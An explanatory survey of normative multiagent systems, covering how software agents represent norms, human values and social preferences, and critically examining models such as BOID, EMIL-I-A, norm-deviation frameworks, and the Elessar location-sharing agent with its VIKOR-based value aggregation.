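# Human values and social preferences in the decisions of normative agents

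## What is a normative agent, and how do values, norms and social preferences differ?

A normative agent is software that represents the norms of the society it acts in and decides, case by case, whether to comply with them. A norm here is an expectation about what someone ought to do in given circumstances, and other people usually react when someone meets or violates it. Computer scientists build such agents for two main purposes. Some populate simulated societies, where hundreds of agents interact over thousands of rounds. Others are designs for personal assistants that act on a user's behalf, for instance by choosing who can see the user's location. The field took much of its vocabulary from sociology, law and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), and later added the psychology of values.

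### Rules an agent can break

Most software cannot break its rules, which are hard constraints. A file server that checks passwords, for example, cannot choose to admit a user without the right one. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) treats norms as soft constraints instead. Agents can decide whether to follow a norm, and the surrounding system monitors them and may punish violations or reward good behaviour. The norm must also be explicit so that the agent can reason about it, which excludes programs that merely happen to comply.

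The two kinds of rule can coexist in one system. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh worked on a programme in which laboratories share ocean sensors, underwater vehicles and data. Software blocks any unauthorised access inside the system, but it cannot stop a researcher who physically holds a borrowed instrument from altering its firmware or posting the data on an outside website. Singh prohibits such actions and attaches a sanction, such as a poor rating or expulsion. One scenario also shows why a designer might want rules that people can break. A researcher discovers a severe algae bloom below the surface of a bay, tells the press without permission, and escapes punishment because the breach protected public health.

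Singh uses "sanction" only for punishments. Later work uses the word more broadly, and more usefully, for any positive or negative reaction to someone following or breaking a norm. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021), a design for agents with emotions, counts a scolding and even a look of disdain as sanctions.

Many of these agents extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which uses terms from everyday psychology to name three data structures. Beliefs hold the agent's information about the world, desires are the states it is set to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has chosen to carry out. On each cycle, the program takes in new events, lists the stored plans that respond to them and fit its current beliefs, selects among those plans, executes a step, and drops any goal it has reached or can no longer reach.

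*Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, by Dignum, Morley and colleagues, brings norms into this loop as events. When a norm's conditions come true, the program posts an event that competes with everything else on the agent's agenda. Dignum and colleagues rejected the more obvious design, a filter that deletes any goal the norms forbid, because an agent with such a filter would obey whenever obedience was feasible, and they wanted obedience to be a decision with a motive behind it. In their design, an academic may have a norm of attending the weekly seminar and still miss it because of an obligation to make a phone call at the same hour. An agent might also never have adopted the norm, or might judge that following it today would defeat its purpose, but they left both cases for later work. They also allow for an unscrupulous agent that responds to a burdensome obligation by planning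 to leave the country.

### How a norm is written down

Singh gives every norm a subject (the party it binds), an object (the party to whom the subject owes it), an antecedent (the condition that brings it into force) and a consequent (what the subject should or should not bring about). Singh also includes the organisation within which the norm holds, but many later designs leave this out.

Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, supply a pair of examples built around a location-sharing app. Frank, a high-school student, has a commitment to his mother Grace: when he is away from home, he will let her know where he is. His uncle Harold, whom he meets in Times Square, prohibits him from sharing Harold's location publicly. In a compact notation, with C for commitment and P for prohibition, these become:

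- C(Frank, Grace, Frank is away from home, Grace knows Frank's location)
- P(Frank, Harold, Frank is with Harold, Harold's location is public)

The slots also determine what counts as a violation. Frank breaks the commitment if its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, meaning he is away and Grace hears nothing. He breaks the prohibition if its antecedent and consequent are both true. Harold's prohibition does not apply while Frank is alone.

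Whether an antecedent holds depends on the context, which is the set of features of a situation that bear on a choice. In Elessar, these include the place, the people present, their relationships to the user and what everyone is doing. When Harold walks up to Frank, the context changes even though Frank has not moved. The Exanna framework, introduced in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), also includes private features that an onlooker cannot see, such as the agent's beliefs and preferences.

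The format's object slot identifies the person to whom Frank owes something, but it doesn't record how badly exposure would hurt Harold or how much Frank would mind that harm.

### Values, and preferences made on the spot

A norm concerns particular conduct in particular circumstances, while a value is broader. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Most of this work uses his theory, which identifies ten values.

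| Group | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and creating for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
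| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back from acts that upset others or break expectations |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

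Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so pursuing power is compatible with pursuing achievement. Values on opposite sides conflict; for example, time spent on one's own success can't be spent helping someone who needs it. People differ widely in how they rank the values, but Schwartz reports the same pattern of oppositions in samples from 67 nations. When researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, no eleventh value emerged. A later summary, *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022), adds that a value affects what someone does only when it is important to that person and relevant to the situation, and that people rarely notice its influence until two values they cherish conflict.

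*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes values, which motivate a person from within, from norms, which motivate through other people's expectations. When the two conflict, a person may follow either one, for example by getting vaccinated despite religious objections or by refusing a vaccination that the rules require.

Agent designers depart from Schwartz's theory in one respect, by letting an agent's ranking of the same values change with context. For Schwartz, the ranking is part of what characterises a person. In Exanna, one example agent gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. Elessar stores each value preference (a ranking of one value over another) with the context in which it holds, so Frank can put recognition above privacy at a mathematics olympiad without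 doing so everywhere.

Preferences, meaning inclinations towards one option over another, may be even less settled. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments in *The Construction of Preference* and concluded that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it. In one study, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino compared two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they had to name a minimum selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little,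 whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

Economists who set out to discredit the result reproduced it. Later experiments eliminated it, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So preferences can be stable, but a designer who asks users once what they prefer and stores the answer is taking a risk. *Fleur* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh), the first of these designs to centre on concern for others, adopts the same contrast: values are relatively stable, while preferences depend on context and form when something triggers them.

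### Four reasons to wear a mask

Fleur also includes an example that separates the ideas well. During a pandemic, the authorities tell people to wear masks. Felix dislikes masks but has tested positive, and he is about to share a room with Elliot, who is healthy and, let us suppose, a stranger. Felix puts on a mask, and he could have any of four reasons for doing so.

He may do it simply because the norm requires it, in which case he would stop if the authorities withdrew the norm.

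He may do it because he values health. This needs no rule. It is a goal that he carries from one situation to the next, so one would expect to find traces of it elsewhere, in what he eats or whether he sees a doctor. (Health is not on Schwartz's list, where security comes closest. Designers tend to pick values that suit their scenario.)

Fear of disapproval would also make Felix wear the mask. Elliot might scowl, or other people might hear about it. Felix would then be protecting himself, and he would take the mask off once he was sure that nobody would object. Schwartz makes a similar distinction among his ten values. Benevolence gives people an inner motive to cooperate, while conformity leads them to cooperate in order to avoid bad outcomes for themselves.

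Or Felix may wear the mask because he cares what happens to Elliot and judges that Elliot's risk outweighs his own discomfort. Only this last reason is a social preference, a preference about outcomes for other people as well as for oneself. Felix would still have this reason if the rule were repealed and nobody were watching. He would also have a reason to act if Elliot stood to lose a day's pay instead of his health, whereas valuing health would give him none. But he would no longer have this reason if his choice had no effect on Elliot. Psychologists measure the weight that a person gives to others' outcomes as social value orientation (SVO). The weight can be zero, and it is negative in competitive people, who would rather see the other person do worse.

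The distinction between a value and a social preference is the hardest of these to maintain. Universalism is by definition concern for everyone's welfare, so if Felix ranks it first, he looks much like someone who cares what happens to Elliot. Exanna, by Tzeng and colleagues, says that values define what is important to an agent, while SVO describes how much its own gain matters relative to other people's. Fleur, by the same three researchers, instead describes SVO as a way of arranging value preferences along self and other dimensions, which makes it sound like part of the value system. The two plainly overlap, but a ranking of values doesn't specify how much of their own welfare people would give up for someone else's. Two people can both rank universalism first and still differ in how much discomfort they would accept to spare a stranger a given risk.

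The act also does not reveal the reason for it. In a simulation that counts masks, all four versions of Felix look the same. Ajmeri and colleagues noted in 2026 that the field still has no metric for telling whether compliance is high because people have internalized a norm or because they fear sanctions. Such a metric would cover only one of the distinctions discussed here.

### From many choices to a norm

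Norm emergence is the process by which most agents in a society come to follow the same rule without anyone imposing it. The threshold for "most" varies. In their definitions for Exanna, Tzeng and colleagues count a rule as a norm when a majority applies it. Researchers who run simulations often require more, such as adoption by 90% of agents, which would exclude a rule that only 70% follow.

Even the stricter threshold measures only regularity, and a norm requires more than that. Dignum and colleagues describe an office where everyone starts at nine because they take their children to school first. At this stage, the shared start time only reflects their schedules. It becomes a norm once the staff see nine o'clock as the standard and so arrive at nine even in the school holidays. Counting the agents that follow a rule cannot by itself distinguish the two cases.

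The norm that emerges can depend on how much the agents care about one another. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) describes simulated societies in which agents decide whether a phone should ring. Among pragmatic users, the norm was to always ring. In a mixed society, which included selfish users who preferred to ignore casual calls from strangers, the norm was to ring only for urgent calls or calls from people the user knows.

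That result gives some support to Tzeng and colleagues' complaint in Fleur that earlier normative agents drew on human values and on theories of sociality (social science accounts of how living among others shapes what an individual does), but had not fully explored social preferences. Which of Felix's four reasons for wearing a mask do existing agents represent? And does it matter if they leave one out, when any of the other three can lead to the same decision?

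## Which theories of social life did early normative agents use?

Most early designers used either role theory or game theory. Role theory, the leading sociological theory of the mid-twentieth century, holds that society attaches expectations to positions such as parent or lecturer, and that people's behavior comes largely from having absorbed those expectations. Game theory starts from individuals who pursue their own payoffs, and treats norms as a result of their interactions.

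The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf illustrated role theory with a Mr Smith, met at a cocktail party. Smith is about 35, a lecturer, married with two children, a Protestant in a mostly Catholic town, an officer of a local political party and a keen card player. These facts let us guess fairly well how he will behave, although each describes a position that somebody else could fill. We can't infer from them how much he would give up for a neighbour.

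Neumann's *Homo Socionicus* (2008) borrowed Mr Smith to test 15 simulation models against role theory. Neumann asked how a norm passes from one agent to another (transmission), what changes an agent so that it follows the norm (transformation), and what the norm does for the whole society (function).

### Cheats and food thieves

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the founding game-theoretic model in 1986. Each of 20 players gets four chances to cheat, such as in an exam. Cheating raises the cheat's score and slightly lowers everyone else's. Any player who sees it may punish the cheat, but punishing lowers the punisher's score too. Each player has a boldness, which sets how readily it cheats, and a vengefulness, which sets how readily it punishes. High scorers leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. After 100 generations, one of five runs had little cheating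 and much punishment, two had moderate levels of both, and two had rampant cheating that almost nobody punished. Axelrod then let players punish those who had failed to punish, and cheating nearly vanished in every run. In later replications, Galán and Izquierdo found that the first game eventually settles with no norm and that the second does not always produce one.

According to Neumann, Axelrod's model covers the transmission and transformation of norms but not their function. Its players have no representation of the norm, so they are not normative agents in the sense used here. Other people affect a player's decision only as possible punishers. The harm from cheating lowers the victims' scores but not the cheat's.

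In Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi's 1995 model, fifty agents look for food on a small grid, and an agent can attack a neighbour who is eating. When two agents fight, both lose 4 units of strength, and the winner takes food worth 40. One population attacked blindly, a second attacked only agents no stronger than the attacker, and a third followed a finders-keepers norm. The third had the fewest attacks, the highest average strength and the most equal distribution of strength. The second had a higher average strength than the first, but the most unequal distribution of the three.

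The model shows what a norm can do for a society, but Conte and Castelfranchi built the norm into the agents. Neumann calls these agents "normative automata" because they can't deviate from it. Conte and Castelfranchi also measured welfare from outside, and the agents don't consider it when they spare an eater who would otherwise go hungry.

### Verhagen's norm-autonomous agents

Harko Verhagen combined elements of both approaches in a doctoral thesis (Stockholm, 2000) and in the article *Simulation of the Learning of Norms* (2001). Verhagen wanted to make a group predictable while leaving its members autonomous. Central control is one solution, but it badly damages autonomy. Boella and colleagues report that Verhagen also considered giving every agent the same built-in social laws, or coordinating agents in ways that include learning norms.

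Agents in this work can have different levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent only carries out plans that someone else has made. Higher up, it chooses its own plans, and above that its own goals. A norm-autonomous agent also chooses its norms, so it can revise its standards for which goals are acceptable.

In the simulation, agents move around a grid that contains two resources, A and B, and each agent scores its possible actions twice. Its self-model holds its own evaluations. Its group-model holds the evaluations it believes the group would make. An autonomy value, *a*, between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

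score of an action = *a* × (self-model score) + (1 − *a*) × (group-model score)

Suppose an agent gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 4, but thinks the group would give them 2 and 8. With an autonomy value of 0.9, A wins by 5.6 to 4.4. With a value of 0.7, B wins by 5.2 to 4.8, and the agent defers to the group.

The agent announces its choice and carries it out. The other members reply with their own evaluations of the situation, and after a set number of replies the agent revises its group-model, giving extra weight to the leader's view. The agent updates its self-model separately, based on the payoff it received, so the group's opinion never directly alters the agent's own evaluations. The two models converge if the others share the agent's views or if doing what the group favours yields a good payoff.

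Verhagen measured internalisation by the gap between agents' self-models and group-models, across all agents and actions. A smaller gap meant that agents had more fully adopted the group's norms as their own. A second measure, norm spreading, recorded how far each agent's picture of the group's norms departed from the average picture. Verhagen had expected greater autonomy to reduce internalisation, but according to Neumann it did not, although it did raise the spreading score. A more influential leader also raised the spreading score without increasing internalisation. That result is hard to interpret, since a higher score on a measure of deviation should mean less agreement. The only prediction that held on both measures was that groups would be more predictable when agents started with matching self-models and group-models.

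Neumann considers the design an advance because its agents represent what their society expects and can still act differently. The objection is to the word "internalisation", because the gap can widen again at any step, whereas psychologists generally think internalised norms are hard to dislodge. The simulation produces something that looks like internalisation but does not model how norms become internalised.

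In Verhagen's model, other group members influence an agent's decision by communicating their expectations. *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, a survey, counts the model among only a few with this kind of learning. In most models, agents learned from their own actions. A group member's reply might reflect how an action would affect that member, but the agent receives only a score, and gives it weight because it comes from the group.

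Generosity appears in one of the models Neumann examined closely, by Savarimuthu and colleagues (2007). Two societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Members of the selfish society offer as little as possible and accept anything above zero. Members of the benevolent society offer more than a fair share and refuse to take more than that themselves. When agents in both societies could update their norms from successful offers, the norms converged and average scores approached those of a perfectly fair society. Societies that kept their original norms did worst. Benevolence in this model is a starting rule about offers, which an agent revises when another offer is more successful, rather than a weight the agent places on the other player's outcome. Neumann instead objects that the convergence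 depends on an adviser agent that knows every successful offer in its society.

Of the 15 models, only Verhagen's and one by Saam and Harrer used internalisation to change what agents do, and Saam and Harrer simply switched it on. Neumann concluded that modellers understood what happens between agents much better than what happens inside them. The problem remained in 2025, when Kammler's *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* gave people's highly individual reactions to a policy as the main difficulty for policymakers.

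### Obligations against desires

Designers who started from logic paid more attention to what happens inside the agent. Dignum (1999), in *Autonomous Agents with Norms*, divided norms into three levels. Conventions apply across a society, contracts bind particular agents to one another, and private norms are those an agent sets for itself. Dignum expressed these norms in deontic logic and used speech act theory, which treats some utterances as actions, to explain how some of them arise. For example, when Frank, the student from the location-sharing example, promises his mother Grace that he will tell her where he is, his promise creates an obligation to tell her.

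Dignum placed all three levels in a BDI architecture, where they can affect which goals and plans an agent selects. In Frank's case, a convention against publicising other people's whereabouts counts against posting a tagged photograph of his uncle. The contract with Grace gives him a reason to text her, and a private rule about not using his phone at meals might delay the text. As in Singh's format for norms, Frank's decision takes Grace into account as someone he owes something, whether or not she is worried about him.

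Once norms and desires are in the same agent, they can conflict. The BOID architecture, which Broersen, Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre described in 2002, takes its name from beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains if-then rules. Starting from what it observes, the agent repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion doesn't contradict anything it has already accepted. Suppose Frank is in a jeweller's shop, buying Grace a surprise birthday present, and his agent has these rules:

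- Belief: if Frank is at the jeweller's, he is away from home.
- Obligation: if he is away from home, Grace knows where he is.
- Desire: if he is at the jeweller's, Grace does not know where he is.
- Obligation: if Grace does not know where he is, she knows that he is safe.

Beliefs come first, so the agent concludes that Frank is away from home. If obligations outrank desires, it then adopts the goal of Grace knowing where he is. This goal blocks the desire, so the surprise is lost. If desires outrank obligations, the agent adopts the goal of keeping Frank's location from her. The first obligation then can't apply, but the second does, so the agent tells Grace that Frank is safe without saying where he is.

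In BOID, an agent is "social" if its obligations override its desires and "selfish" if its desires override its obligations. These labels don't fit Frank, who counts as "selfish" if he breaks a promise to please his mother. BOID can represent a desire for someone else's benefit, but it ranks that desire like any other. The ranking also has no degrees, so if every obligation outranks every desire, the agent will keep a trivial promise no matter how much breaking it would help someone.

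López y López (2003), in *Social power and norms*, modelled power as a means by which agents influence one another, because agents in an open society with different owners cannot count on others to cooperate. Agents adopt and obey norms only after considering their own goals and motivations, and they can decide whether belonging to the society serves those goals. A powerful agent influences these decisions because it can help or harm the agent making them. An agent would seem to have little reason to consider a stranger with no power, even if the stranger would suffer badly from its decision.

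### When an agent stops calculating

People do not always deliberate like this. Few people consider the fine for public nudity before getting dressed. Through internalisation, people come to follow a norm for its own sake rather than for a reward or from fear of punishment. EMIL-I-A, a later design from the European research programme in which Neumann also worked, breaks this process into explicit steps.

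An EMIL-I-A agent tracks each norm's salience, a number from 0 to 1 for how prominent the norm seems in its neighbourhood. Salience rises most when the agent complies, when someone invokes the norm, or when someone fines an offender and explains which norm the offender broke, each of which has a weight of 0.99. A neighbour's compliance or an unexplained fine has a weight of 0.33, and an unpunished violation has a weight of −0.66. At first the agent complies only if it estimates the chance of punishment at above 30%. Once salience has reached 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row, it internalises the norm and stops comparing costs. It drops the norm again if salience falls to 0 and a competing norm overtakes it.

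The designers tested this in a simulated market where 50 agents provided computing services to one another. Sharing a service tied up the provider for a while, so agents could benefit from free-riding. One norm required agents always to share, and another required them to share only if quality would stay high. The designers mixed internalisers in varying proportions with utility-driven agents, which learned from experience which action gave them the most utility. They also changed the supply of services and the quality users wanted during the simulation. The more internalisers a population contained, the larger the share of requests met at the requested quality.

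This is good evidence that prior knowledge of the norms, ready punishment and internalisation together promote cooperation, but weaker evidence for internalisation itself. The internalisers began with both norms already in memory. They also punished offenders without considering the loss to themselves, while the utility-driven agents never punished because doing so reduced their utility. A population that knows the norms and enforces them this freely might cooperate more even without internalisation. A fairer comparison would use agents that know the norms and punish just as readily but never stop calculating utility. Prior knowledge clearly mattered. In another experiment, agents never recognised either norm if nobody knew it at the start, but a population in which 10% knew the norms was able to learn both.

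An EMIL-I-A agent at first treats other agents as enforcers and as evidence of what the group takes seriously. Once it has internalised a norm, the threat of punishment no longer affects its decisions, but the evidence still does. Another agent's need can override the norm in an emergency, as when a driver with a green light stops for an ambulance. But the agent doesn't estimate what the person in need stands to lose. It compares the norm's salience with a fixed salience that the designers gave to each type of emergency. Neighbours also register the exception as an unpunished violation, so frequent emergencies gradually weaken the norm.

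### Justifying a breach

*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) uses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action to assess when breaking a norm is right. In this theory, people who speak in public make claims that others can challenge and that they must be ready to defend. The 2023 framework applies three of these claims to an agent's conduct. Suppose a self-driving car crosses into the oncoming lane and explains that it was avoiding a collision. The objective test is whether a collision was imminent. The subjective test is whether the car believed so. The practical test is whether the manoeuvre was justified in context. Swerving into heavy traffic to avoid a scratched bumper would fail this last test.

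An agent might break a norm to protect its user's interests or values, to serve the public, or to protest against the norm itself. The framework uses court rulings to show which of these reasons hold up, because lawyers, unlike survey respondents, have argued real cases at length and with much at stake. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and a Vermont court held that necessity excused the trespass. Two cases about therapists show how context changes the answer. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected a therapist who had kept session notes confidential. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient had told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and did so two months later. California's Supreme Court held that her parents could sue over the failure to warn her. The harm must also be foreseeable, so an agent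 has no duty to break a rule because of a remote accident that it could not have predicted.

Some of the other cases in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* give its argument less support. The paper uses *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, the case of a baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, to show that personal values do not excuse discrimination. But the Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018 because Colorado's civil rights commission had shown hostility to his religion, and the Court left the broader question open. The paper uses Muhammad Ali's refusal of the draft as its example of justified protest, but the Court overturned his conviction because the draft board had given no reason for rejecting his claim to be a conscientious objector.

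The framework makes the tests usable by turning them into a pattern of argument. In this pattern, an agent ought to protect its client's interest, so if breaking a norm would do that, the agent should break it unless the breach fails one of the three tests. For example, a banker who bends the lending rules to earn a bigger bonus fails the practical test. The framework is conceptual and doesn't specify how a program would judge whether a breach is justified in context, which is the hardest of the three questions.

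Other people matter to such a decision in two ways. The agent must be able to defend its action to them as judges, and it must also consider what happens to them. In *Tarasoff*, for example, the psychiatrist's duty arose from the danger to Tatiana Tarasoff. A public standard of what is justifiable determines how much weight those outcomes get, so the verdict would be the same for a user who would risk a great deal for a stranger as for one who would risk nothing.

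## How does an agent choose when people's values conflict?

Values can conflict within one person and between people. A father may want to know when his daughter reaches the park, but also want no interruptions during a meeting. Frank, the student from the location-sharing example, would like everyone to see that he is in Times Square, but his uncle Harold is standing beside him and wants privacy. A designer can ask the father which wish matters more to him. Frank and Harold share no ranking of their values, so the designer must also decide how much each person's values count.

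### Weighing one person's values

*Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) addresses conflicts between commitments in a phone app. The researchers had built the app for parents and children to make commitments about sharing their locations. In one scenario, Paul wants his eight-year-old daughter Mary to share her location with him when she is at the park, because she is going there alone for the first time. He also wants her not to share it with him between 3 and 5 pm, when he has a meeting. If Mary reaches the park at four, the app has to break one of these commitments. When the paper was written, the app kept the newer one.

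Kayal and colleagues proposed keeping the commitment that better fits the user's values. The user first divides a general pie chart among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility, according to how much each matters in family life. The user then fills in a similar chart for each commitment, showing how far it supports each value. The program compares the charts value by value and favours the commitment whose chart is closer to the general one. Suppose Paul gives safety 30% of his general chart, while his two commitments give it 20% and 50%. The program favours the first commitment on safety, because it is 10 points from Paul's figure rather than 20. Oddly, this means a commitment can lose for supporting safety too strongly.

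To test the idea, Kayal and colleagues asked 396 adults to play a parent or an eight-year-old in a series of short online scenarios. The scenarios produced 1,067 conflicts, and in each one the participant said which commitment they would rather keep. The researchers then compared how well different kinds of information predicted the answers. All of their models allowed for differences between participants.

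| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Which commitment came first | 68.4% |
| Order and values | 75.1% |
| Order and whether the commitment requires or forbids sharing | 77.6% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

Values clearly help when the program is given only the order. It does better still when it is also given which commitment requires sharing and which forbids it, but values then add just 0.3 percentage points, possibly because the type of commitment already reveals much about the values. In a family, a request to share a location often serves safety, and a request not to share it often serves privacy or independence.

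The effect of order may be partly an artefact, because the newer commitment always appeared on the right of the slider participants used to answer. The experiment also covers only conflicts between two wishes of the same person. Kayal and colleagues did not ask what Mary would prefer, or whether it matters that Paul has authority over her.

In this method, the user's general profile stays fixed. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, instead made a value more urgent when recent events had neglected it. Their example is a robot that orders meals for an older person. The robot's program is a BDI agent, and such agents often choose between plans in an order that the programmer has fixed in advance. Here each value has a target and a current level, and the level falls over time if nothing happens to promote the value. The agent chooses the plan that minimises this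 total, added up over all the values:

salience × (shortfall below the target)²

Salience is how relevant the value is to the task. Squaring the shortfall makes one badly neglected value count for more than several slightly neglected ones. Exceeding a target brings no benefit. The agent also evaluates complete plans rather than single steps. For example, if it orders from a local pizzeria, the user can walk there in good weather, which offsets some of the pizza's harm to their health.

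The scenario has four values: desire, health, wealth and sustainability. The agent picks a frozen meal when all four are equally important, and toast when saving money overrides everything else. A third reported result doesn't fit the formula. Cranefield and colleagues report that local pizza is best with equal salience, targets of 100, and current levels of 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. However, desire is already above its target, and the frozen meal does better than the pizza on the other three values. The published numbers give totals of about 6,554 for the frozen meal and 9,521 for the pizza, and the agent should choose the option with the lower total. The program may have used different numbers from the printed ones. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because it is a single worked scenario with no users.

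The robot considers only its user's values. Other people's interests can affect the choice through the user's concern for sustainability, but the robot does not account for a neighbour whom the plan would inconvenience. Cranefield and colleagues left decisions involving several agents to future work. They also did not model norms, arguing that people often choose their norms because of their values. Ajmeri and colleagues objected that an agent without norms would need a complete understanding of values to make morally correct decisions, which is hard to achieve.

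### What an Elessar agent knows

Elessar, the framework behind the Frank and Harold example, combines norms with the values of everyone affected. Each agent has one primary user, the person whose phone it runs on, and treats anyone else affected by its actions as a stakeholder. It draws on three models:

- The user model contains the goals and values of the primary user and the stakeholders, and how they are related.
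- The world model contains the contexts in which the agent acts and the actions open to it.
- The social model contains the norms that apply and the sanctions attached to them.

In the location app, the user's goal is to stay connected with friends and family. The agent can share a location with everyone, common friends, the user's companions or particular people. It looks up the value preferences for the current context. A user can rank two values equally, but the preferences within one context must not form a circle, as they would if Frank put pleasure above privacy, privacy above security and security above pleasure.

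A ranking of Frank's values cannot show how his pleasure compares with Harold's privacy, so Elessar turns preferences into numbers by cardinal voting, in which people rate things on a fixed scale. The agent uses a utility, which measures how well an action promotes a given value for a given person, and a weight, which measures how much that person cares about the value.

The agent accounts for norms only when it estimates the utilities, by considering whether an action complies with them and what sanctions might follow. Harold's ban on public sharing can therefore change the utilities, but the agent will break the ban if other considerations outweigh it.

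Ajmeri and colleagues wanted more than compliance with norms, because an action can respect every norm and still be unfair to someone. They took their standard of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, whose maximin principle favours the option that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Maximising total welfare could sacrifice one person for small gains to many others, which maximin is meant to prevent.

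### Ranking the options with VIKOR

To combine the numbers, Elessar uses VIKOR, a method for choosing between options when the criteria conflict and have no common unit. The name abbreviates the Serbian for "multicriteria optimization and compromise solution". Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, describe its result as a compromise that gives the majority the most "group utility" and leaves the opponent with the least regret. In Elessar, the criteria are the values of each person present, and the procedure has seven steps:

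1. Estimate the utility of each action for each value of each person.
2. For each value, find the highest and lowest utility that any available action gives.
3. Work out what each action loses on each value. The loss is weight × (highest utility − this action's utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility). If all actions give the same utility, the loss is zero. Add the losses to get the action's total loss, S.
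4. Take the action's largest single loss, R.
5. Combine the two into a score, Q, using a number k between 0 and 1: Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R).
6. Rank the actions by S, by R and by Q, with the lowest first.
7. Choose the action with the lowest Q if it beats the next one by at least a threshold, h, or if it also comes first on both S and R. Otherwise, choose any action whose Q is within h of the lowest.

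A high k favours the smallest total loss, and a low k favours avoiding a large loss in any one place. The threshold h is supposed to reflect the user's attitude to risk.

In Times Square, Frank's agent compares sharing with everyone, with common friends, or only with his mother, Grace. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, and privacy and security 1 each. Harold gives privacy a weight of 4 and his other values 1 each. Only four of the eight values affect the comparison, because the rest have the same utility under every option. The first four columns of numbers show the weighted losses, and Q uses k = 0.5.

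| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone produces the smallest total loss, but most of that loss is to Harold's privacy. If Frank shares only with Grace, the total is slightly larger, but no single loss exceeds 2. With k at 0.5, the lower maximum loss outweighs the slightly larger total, so the agent tells only Grace.

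The choice depends on k. Q is 1 − k for sharing with everyone and k/3 for sharing only with Grace, and the two are equal when k is 0.75. The agent tells only Grace when k is below 0.75 and tells everyone when k is above it.

The choice also depends on the threshold h. Sharing only with Grace does not have the lowest S, so it wins only if its lead over sharing with everyone, 0.33, is at least h. Ajmeri and colleagues call it the best solution but do not give h for this example. VIKOR's usual default for three options is 0.5. With that threshold, there would be no outright winner, and the agent could choose either option.

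### What the calculation leaves to chance

Three features of the method deserve more attention than they get in the Elessar work. One is how step 3 rescales the utilities. Harold's privacy has a utility of 1.5 if Frank tells only Grace and 0 otherwise. If the figures were 0.1 and 0, the loss would still be 4, because the formula always scales the gap between the best and worst options to the full weight. The agent would protect Harold as firmly from a trivial exposure as from a serious one, unless someone lowered his weight in that case.

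The rescaling also lets an option that nobody would choose affect the result. Sharing with common friends came last in Times Square. If the app didn't offer it, Q would be 1 − k for sharing with everyone and k for sharing only with Grace. The switching point would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, the setting that Ajmeri and colleagues used, so the two options would tie there.

The most serious problem is that VIKOR can be unfair to one person. R is the largest loss on any one value, whereas Rawls was concerned with the worst-off person. If Frank tells only Grace, he loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, a total of 5. If he tells everyone, Harold loses 4 and Frank loses 0.5. An agent that minimised the largest loss to any one person would therefore not choose to tell only Grace. VIKOR chooses it because Frank's losses are spread over three values, and each loss looks small by itself.

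Losses are arguably the wrong thing to add up. In their simulations, Ajmeri and colleagues measure a person's experience as the weighted sum of utilities. On that measure, telling only Grace gives Frank 0.5 and Harold 7.5, for a total of 8, while telling everyone gives Frank 5 and Harold 1.5, for a total of 6.5. Telling only Grace now has the higher total, but it leaves the worst-off person with 0.5 instead of 1.5. A utilitarian would therefore choose the action in the textbook example of Elessar's fairness, but maximin would rule it out.

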